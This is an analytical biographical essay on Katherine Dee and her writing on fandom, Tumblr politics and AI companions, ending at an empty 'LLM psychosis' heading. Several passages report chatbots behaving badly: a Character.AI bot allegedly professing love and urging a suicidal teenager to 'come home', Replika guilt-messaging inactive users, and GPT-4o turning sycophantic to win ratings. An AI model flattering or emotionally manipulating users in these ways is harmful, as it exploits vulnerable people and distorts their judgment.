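# Katherine Dee: internet-culture reporter and author of the Default Friend newsletter

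## From online role-play to the Default Friend newsletter

Katherine Dee is an American writer on internet culture who became known under the pseudonym Default Friend. As of September 2026, her Reason contributor page lists her as tech correspondent of The Spectator, a staff critic at Tablet and the writer of the newsletter default.blog.

Internet-culture reporting is journalism about the communities, habits and language that form online. Reporters disagree about where the beat ends. Columbia Journalism Review interviewed several, including Ryan Broderick, who treats the internet roughly as an anthropologist would, and Taylor Lorenz, who has argued that "internet culture" is inseparable from the culture at large. Dee's approach resembles Broderick's, and she mostly agrees with Lorenz on this point.

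Dee's work matters to debates about AI because she had spent years among people who conducted friendships and whole invented lives in text before chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude existed. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text to produce replies. A chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant is called an AI companion. When Dee later interviewed people in love with chatbots, or wrote columns about AI's opponents, she recognised habits she had seen before. Three recur throughout her writing: fandom, a community organised around shared devotion to a story, character or celebrity; text role-play, improvised play in writing in which each participant controls one character; and parasocial relationships, one-sided bonds with a celebrity or character who does not know the person.

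### Theatre in a chat room

Dee told the podcast host Steve Hsu that she was online by 1997 and found chat rooms and multiplayer games a much more comfortable way to socialise than school (Hsu, in *Katherine Dee*). She spent most of that time on role-play, which she did for over a decade. She explains how it works in The Common Reader's *Katherine Dee. Finding life where others don't*. Someone sets a scene in a chat room or forum, such as the Harry Potter world, a beach, a high school or an apartment complex. Each player designs a character and writes what that character does. Players control only their own characters, so the others may ignore them or pick a fight. The result resembles a jointly written story, but Dee calls it "more like theater, if anything". She says she was never a great reader and thinks it shows in her prose.

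She went on to film school at New York University and did a string of magazine internships. She planned to write for Vice or BuzzFeed at a time when journalists were becoming internet personalities. Shortly after she graduated, publications began to close, and she left New York. She eventually found success with a newsletter. In The Upheaval's early 2022 interview *Katherine Dee on Our Internet Age*, she recalls that it began in late 2019 and early 2020 as an events listing for the San Francisco Bay Area, pitched "at the intersection of art and tech". By the time of Outsider Theory's *Deep Internet History with Default Friend* (2021), it was called Default Wisdom and covered the history of the internet. Substack, the newsletter platform, chose her as one of its inaugural fellows.

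Dee has described the newsletter as a sort of scrapbook. It mixes essays with interviews, advice, missed connections and a call-in show. On her magazine bylines, the pseudonym gradually gave way to the name Katherine Dee, though she kept using both. At the Consensus conference in 2022, she gave a talk on the history of pseudonyms, on and off the internet. CoinDesk billed the talk as based on the idea that their new popularity might be a return to an older way of living.

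### What an "internet ethnographer" does

Dee calls herself an "Internet ethnographer", according to The Unspeakable Podcast's *Katherine Dee on Anti-Natalism, Incel Slang, and WHOTO's Afraid of AI* (2025). Ethnographers study a community by spending time among its members. *Katherine Dee*, a page on Metalabel, where artists sell their work, describes her as "somewhere between Internet anthropologist, culture reporter, and historian".

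Dee gives the fullest account of her method in an October 2021 podcast, *Internet History, Tumblr and the Marketplace of Ideas with Katherine Dee* (Jarvis, 2021). She says she has interviewed hundreds of people and talks to someone every day about their life online. She wants to know how an idea spread, and she calls her own opinions "totally irrelevant" to the work. Withholding judgment is a common pose in journalism, but it helps Dee in practice because people with embarrassing attachments talk to her.

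It is also only partly true. Dee told Hsu that subscribers are probably paying more for her perspective and a glimpse into her life, "almost" a parasocial thing, than for the work itself. A writer who sells her point of view can't be entirely absent from her writing. Her method also has the usual limit of ethnography without a sample. Talking to a hundred people who used a website can show what happened to them there, but it's a poor way to learn how common their experiences were. Dee knows this problem well and has complained about it in other people's reporting, including in her essay on Tumblr.

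### Tumblr and American politics

That essay, *Tumblr Transformed American Politics*, published in The American Conservative, is probably her best-known piece. It is about where "wokeness", the new vocabulary of race, gender and identity, had come from and why it had spread so fast, a question that preoccupied conservatives and centrists at the time. Dee thought that universities, the usual explanation, had exposed too few students to the relevant ideas to account for their spread. James Lindsay, a prominent advocate of the university theory, had himself published a figure suggesting that only 2 percent of students graduated in fields where they would have met those ideas.

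Her candidate was Tumblr, a blogging platform popular with teenagers, in the years 2013 to 2015. Fans had long gathered on sites that took effort to find and join. Drawing on the fan-studies scholar Casey Fiesler, Dee describes a mass move from those sites to Tumblr, where joining a fandom took little more than posting. Tumblr was also very hard to filter. Users saw whatever the people they followed reposted, so a teenager who came for *Doctor Who* also got arguments about gender. (Dee suspects this contributed to the trigger warnings of the 2010s, since a warning was a reader's main protection.) Fandoms merged, most famously in "SuperWhoLock", which combined three television shows, and political ideas mixed in with them. Some identity labels then developed fandoms of their own, with role-play and a distinct look. Dee says most people in them had little experience of living as the thing the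 label named.

Journalists supply the last step. Newsrooms were cutting budgets, and writers at places like BuzzFeed searched Tumblr for cheap stories. Dee's example is the "Holmies", supposed fans of the man who carried out the 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado. According to an account she quotes from a PBS documentary, there were six to ten Holmies until BuzzFeed published a list about them. The coverage made it sound as if there were tens of thousands, and it drew more people in.

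For the essay, Dee interviewed about 100 Tumblr users. Everyone under 25, and almost everyone under 30, had first encountered fandom on Tumblr, and most of the interviewees said they first encountered identity politics there too. This is decent evidence for the early part of the chain, but she asked only Tumblr users. People of the same age who never had an account might have picked up the same ideas a year later from Twitter or a roommate. The evidence for the later part is weaker. The Holmies show that reporters can make a tiny group seem larger than it is, but they have nothing to do with identity politics. When The Upheaval asked how the process worked, Dee answered with a hypothetical case in which a campus sandwich becomes a cultural-appropriation scandal. The essay doesn't trace any idea from a Tumblr post through a newsroom into a law, a party platform or a company's rules.

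Later writing mostly supports the modest version of the claim. In *How Tumblr raised a generation of feminists* (2024), Briony Hannell, who wrote a scholarly book on Tumblr and feminism, reports that the site introduced her to feminist politics as a teenager. An essay on Tumblr from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, reaches much the same view as Dee, but it relies on Dee's own interviews, so it isn't independent evidence. In The Spectator's *‘Woke’ was invented by angry schoolgirls on Tumblr*, another former user remembers the politics there as garbled material from American college syllabuses, which suggests that the ideas began in universities. Dee accepts this in part. She told Jarvis that many of the ideas did come from academia and that Tumblr only spread them.

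The timing is a bigger problem for her argument. Astral Codex Ten's *The Rise And Fall Of Online Culture Wars* points out that the three big early feminist blogs, Pandagon, Shakesville and Feministing, all peaked around 2008 to 2009, so this kind of politics had a sizeable online audience years before Dee's "super-spreader" event. Dee answered a similar objection, about the activist groups of the 1990s, by saying that the ideas stayed niche until they reached 15- and 16-year-olds, who set trends better than anyone. That could well be right, but in the same answer she dates the change to around 2008, when Tumblr was about a year old, while her essay dates it to 2013. Her argument holds up as an account of how a great many teenagers met these ideas, but it remains a hypothesis about American politics, which the essay's title promises to explain.

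### The wave of sex negativity

In spring 2021 Dee predicted a "coming wave of sex negativity", meaning a turn against sex positivity, the view that consensual sex is good and calls for no shame or restraint. She wrote that people did not want "to be atomized". She later called the post a mess. When The Upheaval asked her to restate it, she separated how people talk about sex from what they do. Americans were already having less sex while the media grew more explicit. She said the talk would change, partly because scepticism about casual sex had become countercultural. She gave The Signal (2021) a simpler reason, that the pendulum is always swinging.

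Dee was early and largely right about how people would talk about sex. Six months after her forecast, *Why Sex-Positive Feminism Is Falling Out of Fashion* (Goldberg, 2021) described Oxford students who agreed with the anti-pornography feminism that their teacher had expected them to find prudish. In May 2023, Refinery29 (2023) was interviewing women in their twenties about sex-negative feminism. By 2025 the change had reached law and company policy, according to *Safe Sex in the Age of Big Tech Feminism* (Dvoskin and Kadri, 2025), which describes lawmakers and technology firms regulating online sexuality in the name of feminism.

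New York Times columnist Michelle Goldberg returned to the forecast a year later in *A modern manifesto against sex positivity* (2022) and noted that one predicted change in behaviour, a shift toward earlier childbearing among the upper-middle class, had not arrived. By then Dee was emphasising the distinction between talk and behaviour more. In *A Fairer Sex?* (2022), her Washington Examiner review of a book by Christine Emba, she cited federal figures giving American women aged 25 to 49 an average of 4.3 lifetime partners, which hardly suggests excess that needs correcting. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the forecast much easier to satisfy, and Dee herself contributed to that talk, including through quotes in Emba's book. She has since made fun of commentators, herself included, who pick an existing trend, dig up an old article and announce "I predicted this" (Reletter's *default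 wisdom*).

### Technology as the real culture war

Dee made her most ambitious early argument in the same 2021 post. She holds that the lasting division in American life will be between people who accept a life augmented by technology and people who want a natural one, and that left and right will matter less. She expects three camps: large technology companies, optimists who think people can put the tools to good use, and opponents of technology. She told The Upheaval that people would first notice this division in sex and gender, because technology had caused changes there that everyone blames on ideology.

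As evidence, Dee points to similarities among Marvel fans, followers of Korean pop groups, left-wing activists, parts of the online right and pro-anorexia forums, all of which, she says, label, archive, work for free and form mobs. She concludes that how people communicate matters at least as much as what they say. Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that people will sort themselves by their attitude to technology, because groups that communicate in the same way can still oppose each other.

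Events have supported the idea better than its logic does. RealClearBooks' *One Woman's Rage against the Machine* (2025) credited Dee with the argument and described it as coming true in the quarrel between Donald Trump's populist supporters and his new allies from Silicon Valley. That quarrel is real, but it took place within one party's coalition and falls short of replacing the parties.

### Outlets and politics

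After The American Conservative, Dee wrote for the Washington Examiner, where the Emba review is typical of her criticism, and then for various magazines. Khan's podcast introduction, *Katherine Dee*, lists Tablet, UnHerd and The American Mind among her regular outlets and mentions a new piece for Compact, "Why You're Never Leaving Twitter". In her October 2024 essay, *No, Culture is Not Stuck*, Dee argues that critics who see a stagnant culture are looking at dead media. Dee, a former role-player herself, says the new art forms include mood boards, online sketch comedy and the collaborative storytelling that goes into an internet persona.

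Several of these magazines are on the right, and readers tend to place her there too. She is more hesitant, telling Hsu that she probably skews "more right than left" and then "more center than right", that she moves vaguely in the right-wing sphere, and that her content isn't right-wing. Her work partly supports this, since Reason is libertarian and much of her writing about fandom isn't partisan. But the Tumblr essay is less neutral than she suggests. In it she refers to "excesses" and calls some of the identities she describes "pure fiction".

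### Podcast, zine and seminar

Dee co-hosted the podcast After the Orgy in 2021 and 2022 and later hosted The Computer Room, about internet culture. Her zine, egirl 001, is closer to the ethnography. She made the 32-page colour zine with the publisher 2dcloud and Metalabel, and it follows the "e-girl", a young woman whose persona exists online, from 1982 to 2024. In Elephant's *Katherine Dee (Default Friend) on the Evolution of the E-Girl*, she says she wanted to leave a physical record of e-girls because they are influential and disposable. The interview that stayed with her, which was not printed, was with a man in his thirties who had followed young women from imageboard to private Tumblr to chat server, archiving them without being friends with any. Dee doesn't sneer at him, and says she is more a fan than someone who has fans.

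In April 2025 Dee and the writer Peter Limberg ran Internet Real Life, a series of four Friday sessions on Zoom, each with a guest talk and questions. Metalabel advertised it as a search for a way to relate to the internet beyond "naive optimism or doomer pessimism", and it sold out at $40. Dee also bought the Friend, a wearable AI companion, and discussed it with the podcasters Van Etten and Keller in *Episode 6*. She had already called herself the device's target customer in her newsletter, because she loved AI companions and text role-play and knew she was prone to getting attached even though she understood the psychology.

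## Reporting on AI girlfriends and chatbot lovers, 2021 to spring 2025

Dee came to AI companions through people who love fictional characters. By her own later account, she began reporting on them in 2023. Her early essay on the subject for UnHerd, a British opinion site, has one line about chatbots, where she asks whether fancying someone you've messaged on Tinder but never met is so different from talking to a chatbot that speaks in the voice of your favourite character. Over the next two years she developed that comparison into her main claim about AI, the continuity argument that AI companionship extends older habits such as fandom, role-play and erotic fiction.

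Dee was less interested in the machines themselves. In 2023 Hsu suggested that men would take to sex machines once the embarrassment wore off, but Dee doubted it. She said that wanting a doll requires sustained attraction to the doll itself, which is nearly an orientation of its own. She had seen many incels (men who call themselves involuntarily celibate) take offence at the idea that a robot would satisfy them. Others were devoted to an idealised anime woman, but they were attracted to her as a character.

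### Fictosexuals and their fictive others

Fictosexuality is sexual attraction to fictional characters, and fictoromance is the romantic equivalent. People in these communities call the character they love a "fictive other", or f/o, a play on "significant other". Self-shipping, from "relationship", means imagining oneself in a relationship with a character, usually through fan fiction, drawing or role-play. In Japanese-influenced fandom, women who do this call themselves yumejoshi.

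The best-known fictosexual is Akihiko Kondo, a Japanese man who held an unofficial wedding with the computer-generated pop singer Hatsune Miku in 2018. Dee returned to him in The Spectator's *I'm in love with a 2D character*, noting that 39 guests came. In the UnHerd essay, she used him to introduce a handful of studies suggesting that fictosexuals aren't delusional but know their love is one-sided and feel it anyway, which is called the "fictophilic paradox". Preliminary data also linked fictosexuality to autistic traits. Dee then argued that the paradox is common, citing fans who love Taylor Swift without expecting anything back, readers who fall for Mr Darcy, and Dante, who adored Beatrice after meeting her twice.

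Dee is more uneasy in that essay than in her later work. She retells a story from the sociologist Sherry Turkle about Peter, who fell in love with a woman in a text-based virtual world and flew from North Carolina to Oregon to meet her, only to find no chemistry. When he reread months of chat logs, he couldn't find the warmth he remembered, and he concluded that he had supplied it himself. Dee thought that everyone does this to some degree, and that the more time people spend in imaginary worlds, the worse they get at reading the real one.

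Dee's definition of fictosexuality also broadened over time. The UnHerd essay defines fictosexuals as people attracted only to fictional characters. In *He's A Cartoon. The Love She Feels Is Real*, an interview for Bustle, Joe uses the word the same way and mentions a fictosexuality forum with 18,000 members, though some are presumably just curious. By 2025 Dee was describing a spectrum that starts with the kind of crush everyone has had. This broader meaning makes the unusual cases easier to sympathise with, but it also makes the continuity argument true almost by definition.

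Her most detailed case is a young man she calls Puppet, whose fictive other is Bro Strider, a character in the web comic *Homestuck*. She discussed him with Henry Oliver of The Common Reader on the day she published her interview with Puppet. They spoke in 2025, some time after February, when OpenAI released the "deep research" feature that Dee mentions using. Puppet had told her that the relationship consists of writing, drawing and fantasising, and that he has bought a body pillow. His devotion reminded her of Mirabai, the 16th-century Hindu poet who wrote of her love for the god Krishna. Dee had discovered Mirabai in her last year of college and was struck that anyone could feel such love for something non-physical. She thinks people would take Puppet more seriously if his beloved came from a great novel.

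Oliver wasn't sure. He said teenage girls used to write to the novelist Diana Wynne Jones about being in love with one of her wizards, but they didn't organise their daily lives around him. Dee replied that the main new element is merchandise and that fictosexuals mostly make art. She is probably right about snobbery. But while Mirabai's state of mind and a fictosexual's may feel alike from the inside, they differ because Mirabai believed that Krishna existed and could hear her, and a fictosexual, on Dee's own account, knows that the character can't.

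### AI boyfriends as proxy and as play

In 2024 Dee wrote directly about AI partners. Commentators mostly worried that men would abandon women for AI girlfriends, but she thought AI boyfriends would be the more complicated matter. In Blaze Media's *More people want romance with robots and cartoons*, which probably dates from that year, she predicted four uses for them. They would replace human partners for a small minority, such as committed fictosexuals. Other people would use them for play, like *The Sims*, or as erotica, like romance novels. Scammers would use them to deceive gullible people. She expected erotica to be the most popular use.

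She called all of it "a proxy" for human company. She wrote that people who had only an AI partner were mostly people who couldn't find a human one. She cited another of Turkle's stories, about Richard, a severely disabled man who had been abused by care workers and still preferred them to a robot, because a cruel aide "had a story" that he could find out about. Dee also drew on the Japanese writer Honda Toru and on Cait Calder, a fictosexual she interviewed. Both gave her the impression that their orientation was partly a response to circumstances. These examples are thin support for a claim about what people in general want, and a year later one of her interviewees contradicted that claim by telling her that his fictive other nourished him more than people did.

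Dee first made the continuity argument in full that September, in the Washington Examiner's *Why more women will have AI boyfriends* (2024). A reader had told her that women would have no use for an AI boyfriend because they couldn't treat one as an ATM. Dee answered that AI boyfriends belong on a "continuum" with literary erotica, fan fiction in which the author appears as a character, text role-play and dating simulators, and that women already dominate most of these. She also cited the psychologist Marjorie Taylor, who found that children with elaborate imaginary companions are more often creative than disturbed, and that adults engage in similar play under other names. Dee acknowledged that escapism can turn unhealthy, for instance when a user reads jealousy into a chatbot's neutral reply. She gave no usage figures, so her forecast that women will outnumber men extrapolates from what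 women already read and write.

Seven weeks later, Dee wrote a column for UnHerd (2024) about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become infatuated with a chatbot on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to fictional characters. He died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother sued the company. Dee wrote that this type of relationship "isn't new" and that Setzer's journal suggested he knew what was real. But she argued that chatbots add something new. A child who projects feelings onto a teddy bear controls the whole game and eventually gets bored, which is why most children find other children more fun. A chatbot stays interesting, as a person does, but it won't push back against bad behaviour as people will.

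This is the most precise thing she wrote about AI companions in these years, and it counts against her own argument. A daydream runs out, and text role-play can go on indefinitely but no player controls the others. A chatbot gives the user both endless replies and nearly all of the control, which none of the older habits on her list did. She was less clear about what she wanted done. She said that better safeguards might have saved Setzer, but that content warnings wouldn't solve the wider problem of a "mass retreat into the imagination". She asked for safeguards against that retreat without describing any. In August 2025, again for UnHerd (2025), she wrote that his death was not evidence that AI companions are uniquely dangerous.

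### Claude as psychoanalyst

Dee also bought a Friend in 2024, a necklace that listens all the time and comments by text message. According to Fortune (2024), its young founder, Avi Schiffmann, had bought the web address friend.com for $1.8 million of the $2.5 million he had raised. A year later he put 11,000 advertisements in the New York subway, but had sold only about 3,000 necklaces and shipped about 1,000 (Fortune, 2025), so Dee was an unusually early buyer. The blurb for a later podcast, Future Commerce's *Katherine Dee on Digital Hauntings, Friend AI, and the E-Girl Timeline*, lists the necklace's "failed attempt at god replacement" among the topics.

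Her attachment to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, went much further. *The People Who Fall in Love With Chatbots*, her April 2025 article in the technology and culture publication Pirate Wires, describes how she asked Claude to play her psychoanalyst during a hard stretch of pregnancy. ChatGPT wrote the prompt, which called for a distinguished analyst in the tradition of Carl Jung, with an interest in archetypes and dreams. Dee recognized the irony, since ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, had imitated a therapist in the 1960s by matching patterns in what people typed, and some users were convinced that it understood them.

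She told Claude about a recurring fantasy of running away to Cambodia. It replied that Cambodia was only a backdrop and that she wanted to escape other people's demands. She felt understood, and she thought the interpretation was correct, if "depressingly basic". When a conversation reached around 500 pages and Claude could not continue it, she began another. At one point she was paying for several accounts and had trained each to play the same analyst.

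She never thought Claude was sentient, and compares her state to a theatregoer's belief that the man on stage is Macbeth until the curtain falls. But she became "really, seriously attached". She tried erotic role-play, but Claude refused. She drew the analyst as tall, wiry and dark-haired, wrote scripts in his voice and had an AI voice generator read them aloud. After the baby was born the attachment faded, and she stopped needing him, "or rather, stopped needing it". She concluded that she had been projecting onto a blank surface, as she had done with people online.

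It's a good account of how someone can be attached to a chatbot without being deceived by it. But the woman who gives it has long practice at playing characters in text, and someone without that practice might find it harder to tell the analyst from the software.

### What the other users wanted

Dee's essay was partly a reply to the press. In January 2025 Hill (2025) had told New York Times readers about Ayrin, a 28-year-old with a busy social life who spent hours a day with a ChatGPT boyfriend. Dee thought that even compassionate stories of this kind relied on shock and treated the affection as unprecedented. (She told Oliver something rather different, that she was surprised by how little judgment there was in the coverage.)

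The users she interviewed wanted different things. Amelia, a 24-year-old student from a conservative Christian background, practised setting romantic boundaries without fear of rejection or guilt. A woman identified as T. made a "comfort character" on Character.AI at a bad time in her life. She cried while he told her she wasn't a monster, and tried to make him hate her by arguing with him. Nicholas became attached to a chatbot version of an anime character while he was isolated. Tamara, 26 and a yumejoshi, liked role-play that ran on her own schedule and didn't have to suit anyone else. Eva, 27 and asexual, called her relationship with her fictive other "a love letter to myself". P., a former Pentecostal in his late twenties, said that connecting with his fictive other "felt like communion". Jeremy Fox, a therapist, suggested the phrase "courtship simulators" to Dee for what women get from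 AI companions.

Dee reports that spiritual language came up even more often than loneliness. But P. and the others she quotes on this point were talking about fictional characters, and she doesn't say that they or Eva used chatbots. She applies their motives to AI "by extension", which assumes the continuity she is trying to show. She describes chatbot use by only four people besides herself. Their cases refute the idea that all such users are simply lonely, but can't show how common any motive is or how the users fared afterwards.

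The variety, at least, has independent support. The sociologist James Muldoon interviewed chatbot users for his book *Love Machines*, and the Otago Daily Times' *Cuddling up to the computer* describes a similar range, including a grieving daughter who built a gentler version of her difficult mother and a man thinking of adopting children with his AI girlfriend.

### The continuity argument and its critics

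Dee's argument, pieced together from these essays, is that people have always loved figures who can't love them back, and usually know it. They have built practices around that love, such as fan fiction, role-play and self-shipping, which give them comfort, rehearsal, pleasure and sometimes something like worship. Chatbot users do recognisably the same thing when they choose a character, set a scene and fill the gaps from imagination. Dee therefore sees AI as a new tool for an old activity, and thinks observers who believe it has no precedent will mistake its users for mad or desperate people.

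The history is sound, and the claim about chatbot users is plausible. But Dee found her interviewees largely in fandom, and people who were self-shipping before chatbots existed will naturally say that a chatbot feels like self-shipping. A man who opened ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet and drifted into a romance over six months might describe it quite differently. Ayrin's case, from outside Dee's sample, gives the argument some support. Hill reports that Ayrin's affair began with an Instagram video of a woman asking ChatGPT to play a neglectful boyfriend, which is role-play.

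People often conclude from the continuity view that there is little to worry about, but that doesn't follow. Gambling is ancient, but we can't judge from that whether a casino app is safe. Dee held the continuity view in both her alarmed Setzer column and her reassuring Pirate Wires essay. A chatbot is also run by a company, which can change it overnight to keep a user subscribed, as no publisher can do with Mr Darcy. Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that AI companion products can turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design. Dee hardly considers the company's role in the Pirate Wires essay, though she took it up that summer.

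Dee does quote Robert Brooks, an evolutionary biologist and the author of *Artificial Intimacy*, who warned her about "junk food intimacy". A week of potato chips won't starve you, he said, but you shouldn't live that way. Dee grants that the analogy works if a companion is a kind of sex toy, as one specialist had called it, but she argues that "superficial" is the wrong word for relationships that people enter for creative, emotional and spiritual reasons. Her reply misses Brooks's point, because he was talking about what the habit does for people over time and she answered with why they take it up. Her own case fits either view, since she leaned on Claude for a while and then stopped, but one person's recovery from a crush can't show what happens to people who don't stop.

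### Writing with ChatGPT

In 2023 Dee told Hsu that GPT was no threat to writers who, like her, sell themselves. She thought formulaic work was at risk, particularly that of community managers, 23-year-olds who earned $30,000 a year posting stock replies on social media. That day she had paid for ChatGPT for the first time and asked it to shorten a 4,000-word draft of a piece commissioned at 1,300 words. She tried several prompts and liked none of the results.

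By the time Dee spoke to The Common Reader, she was using AI constantly. She used it to correct her grammar, find contact details and test whether an argument made sense, and it had replaced Google for her. She said it wasn't always good at judging whether she was overreacting to quarrels on Twitter, but slowing down to ask made her a little more rational. She believed she could recognise AI prose by its register, including its frequent use of "crucial" and "realm", and said she would bet money that one prominent writer of news digests was using AI.

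Dee regards prompting as creative work. She is proud of the pictures she has made with the image generator Midjourney because her taste shaped both the prompts and the selection, though she would be prouder if she had painted them. In the Washington Examiner, she described inviting a friend to role-play in a world built from those pictures. Her best case for AI companions was this kind of use, where the technology gives two people something to imagine together.

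Dee told Oliver that fandom was less welcoming to AI. Many fans objected to AI-written fiction because of how companies had obtained the training data. Others objected because fan fiction is a labour of love, and even a clumsy drawing can move people who see the effort in it. Defenders answered that AI helps people who write badly or whose first language isn't English. Dee sympathised with both sides. She found more tolerance for AI in role-play, where a bot is always available and users needn't feel embarrassed. In transcripts that users had published, she noticed people dropping the etiquette they would observe with a human partner and, in sexual role-play, going straight to the sex. She thought the social side of the hobby might suffer.

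She worried most about people who start prompting before they have developed any taste. Oliver asked whether her own years of role-play had carried the same risk. She said no, because everything in those games came from her or from other people, whereas a beginner with a chatbot doesn't know "how you're gonna get walled in". She had no interviews with young users to support this. When Oliver suggested that they would get bored, she said they might get stuck, or might innovate more because they were starting somewhere completely different.

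## Companions, delusion and techno-animism, summer 2025 to 2026

In an UnHerd article on 3 August 2025, Dee applied the continuity argument to teenagers, just after CBS News reported that more than 70 percent of them had used AI companions. She argued that anyone who feared for a generation lost in imaginary worlds would also have to condemn Beatlemania, *The Lord of the Rings* and Harry Potter. By the end, she had shifted from asking whether people should have such relationships to asking "who profits from these relationships and how".

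The article is about teenagers but contains very little about them, and the only one in it is Sewell Setzer III. The contented users in it are Tamara, 26, from the Pirate Wires interviews, and Mike, 49, whom CNBC had featured and who grew up watching R2-D2 and the talking car in *Knight Rider*. Both were attached to fictional characters long before they used a chatbot.

### What surveys found about young users

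The CBS figure matches a survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a group that advises families about media. The figure can't support the claim by the group's chief executive, James Steyer, in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, that this is "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines". According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey's definition of a companion included ChatGPT as well as dedicated apps like Character.AI. The 70 percent also includes occasional users, and CBS put regular users at half of all teenagers. Nor does using a companion mean being attached to one. In a survey of Americans and Britons by the independent researcher Walter Pasquarelli, cited in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, nearly 80 percent of those aged 18 to 34 had some experience of chatbots for companionship,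 but fewer than 10 percent of each age group reported an emotional bond with an AI system.

In November 2026, Gallup conducted the largest survey, of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and about 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least three-quarters of the companion users also had a close friend offline. On this point, the survey supports Dee's view over Steyer's, because most of the companion users have added a chatbot to their friendships rather than replaced them.

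Gallup also found that those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but this correlation doesn't show which causes the other. Lonely teenagers may turn to chatbots, which fits Dee's account, or evenings with a chatbot may leave less time for friends, which fits Steyer's. Something else, such as depression or a move to a new school, could cause both. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart by surveying people once. They would have to follow the same teenagers for a year or two to see whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

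For the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), Elon University surveyed 1,000 adults who use chatbots socially in May 2026. Many reported comfort and good advice, but more than a third said their bot agreed with them too much, and a majority predicted that AI would deepen isolation. The complaint about agreement is more telling than the prediction, which is only an opinion, because a Harry Potter book can't agree with its reader. Lee Rainie, who directs the center, calls these relationships "wholly new", which Dee denies.

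### Setzer and the Björk fan

Dee's treatment of Setzer's death is the weakest part of the UnHerd article. She compares him to Ricardo López, who killed himself in 1996 after becoming obsessed with the singer Björk, and concludes that any intense parasocial relationship calls for care when the person in it is vulnerable. She leaves out that López had first mailed Björk a bomb, which police intercepted. He couldn't stand that she had a life of her own, and he was enraged that she was involved with someone else. Björk didn't know him and never wrote back.

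Setzer's chatbot companion had no life of its own and always replied. According to his mother's lawsuit, it professed love for him and, in their last exchange, urged him to come home to it. In *AI friends too cheap to meter*, the technology writer Jasmine Sun (2025) makes the general objection that someone can be parasocially attached to a celebrity, "but they won't pretend to love you back". She adds that slot machines and cigarettes are addictive but don't contain their own false advertising, whereas Replika, a companion app, messages inactive users to say how much it has missed them.

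Dee writes of fans and chatbot users that "the difference is responsiveness, not depth", and she seems to treat responsiveness as a minor feature. But most of what happened in Setzer's case was a chatbot responding to him. A parasocial bond is one-sided by definition, so the term no longer fits once the other side replies to the user by name. This doesn't prove that the chatbot caused his death, but López's case can't settle the question, because it lacked the responsiveness in dispute.

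The law has also moved away from Dee's comparison of chatbots to Beatles records and Harry Potter, which are speech. In January 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits with families whose children had died by suicide or come to other harm after using the app. Axios reports that courts had treated the chatbot as a product, not as protected speech. A court can ask whether a product's maker designed it carelessly, which is closer to the question Dee wanted people to ask about profit.

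### Who profits

Dee asks who owns the intimacy between a user and a *Game of Thrones* chatbot, and wrongly says that on Character.AI "the answer to that is Google". In August 2024 Google took a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language-model technology and hired its two founders, both former Google engineers, along with part of the research team, but it didn't buy the company. Character.AI stayed separate and kept running the service. A licence to use a model doesn't give Google ownership of what a teenager typed into it. Google did have a close financial tie to the company, though, and Setzer's mother sued both.

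Dee's argument about pricing is stronger. Replika sold "relationship upgrades" and Character.AI charged extra for companions with better memory. She calls this the commodification of parasocial relationships and puts OnlyFans and Substack in the same category, which is candid, since she sells her own newsletter on Substack. But the comparison with Substack is limited, because a newsletter writer can't hold a private conversation with every subscriber all night.

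Muldoon and Parke's term "cruel companionship" adapts the theorist Lauren Berlant's "cruel optimism", an attachment to a hope that gets in the way of the life it promises. They argue that a companion company faces an "engagement–wellbeing paradox". Customers come because they are lonely, and the company earns most from those who keep coming, so it can profit by prolonging the loneliness it offers to relieve. They add that companies also profit from data, citing a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 romantic chatbot apps which found that more than 90 percent sold user data to third parties.

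This fills a gap in Dee's article, which says that the "corporate hand" reaches deeper into AI companionship than into fandom but doesn't explain how. Their paper is theoretical, though, and describes an incentive without measuring how many users end up worse off. It also excludes children and general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose makers they think have markedly different incentives. It therefore applies directly to Replika, but only by analogy to Setzer or to Dee's psychoanalyst. Sun is more critical of the companies that make general-purpose chatbots. She says that GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model of 2024 and 2025, became sycophantic because OpenAI trained it to win more thumbs-up ratings from users.

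### The tulpa in your pocket

Four days after the UnHerd article, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was terser. People who had grown close to the old model were distraught. Sun quotes a homeless Reddit user who wrote "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning" and added that using AI as a crutch for social interaction wasn't healthy. Others compared the change to abuse or bereavement. OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying customers.

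Dee took the mourners' side in "The Tulpa in Your Pocket", published in her newsletter on 11 August. In Western occultism, and in the internet communities that borrowed the word, a tulpa is a being that someone creates by concentrating on it. Dee described LLMs using the related terms "thoughtform", an entity made by one person's attention, and "egregore", one that a group sustains. She also discussed the "glyphs" that people reported on r/AISoulmates, a Reddit forum for those in relationships with chatbots. Glyphs are strings of symbols that appear in long mystical conversations with a chatbot, and some users treat them as a private language or a way to call back a lost persona.

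As a description of the software, this is metaphor. A companion's replies come from a trained model, its maker's instructions and the text of the conversation, and the user's attention does not conjure them. But some of what the metaphor implies about users is sound. Users do write much of the companion by choosing its name, correcting its tone and rewarding the lines they like. Many people also shape it together when they swap prompts on a forum or rate the answers that OpenAI then trains on. The grief was real too, because someone who loses a nightly conversation has lost something even if nobody was on the other end.

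The glyphs are poor evidence for anything beyond this, including a shared spirit. Thousands of people were talking to the same model, so similar prompts would produce similar symbols, and forum members copy each other.

The mourning also shows a flaw in the egregore metaphor. An egregore is supposed to fade when its group stops paying attention, but GPT-4o disappeared because a company changed a setting, while its devotees were paying as much attention as they could. Occult vocabulary has terms for the person who makes the spirit and the group that sustains it, but not for a company that controls access to it. Dee had been writing about that control eight days earlier.

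### LLM psychosis

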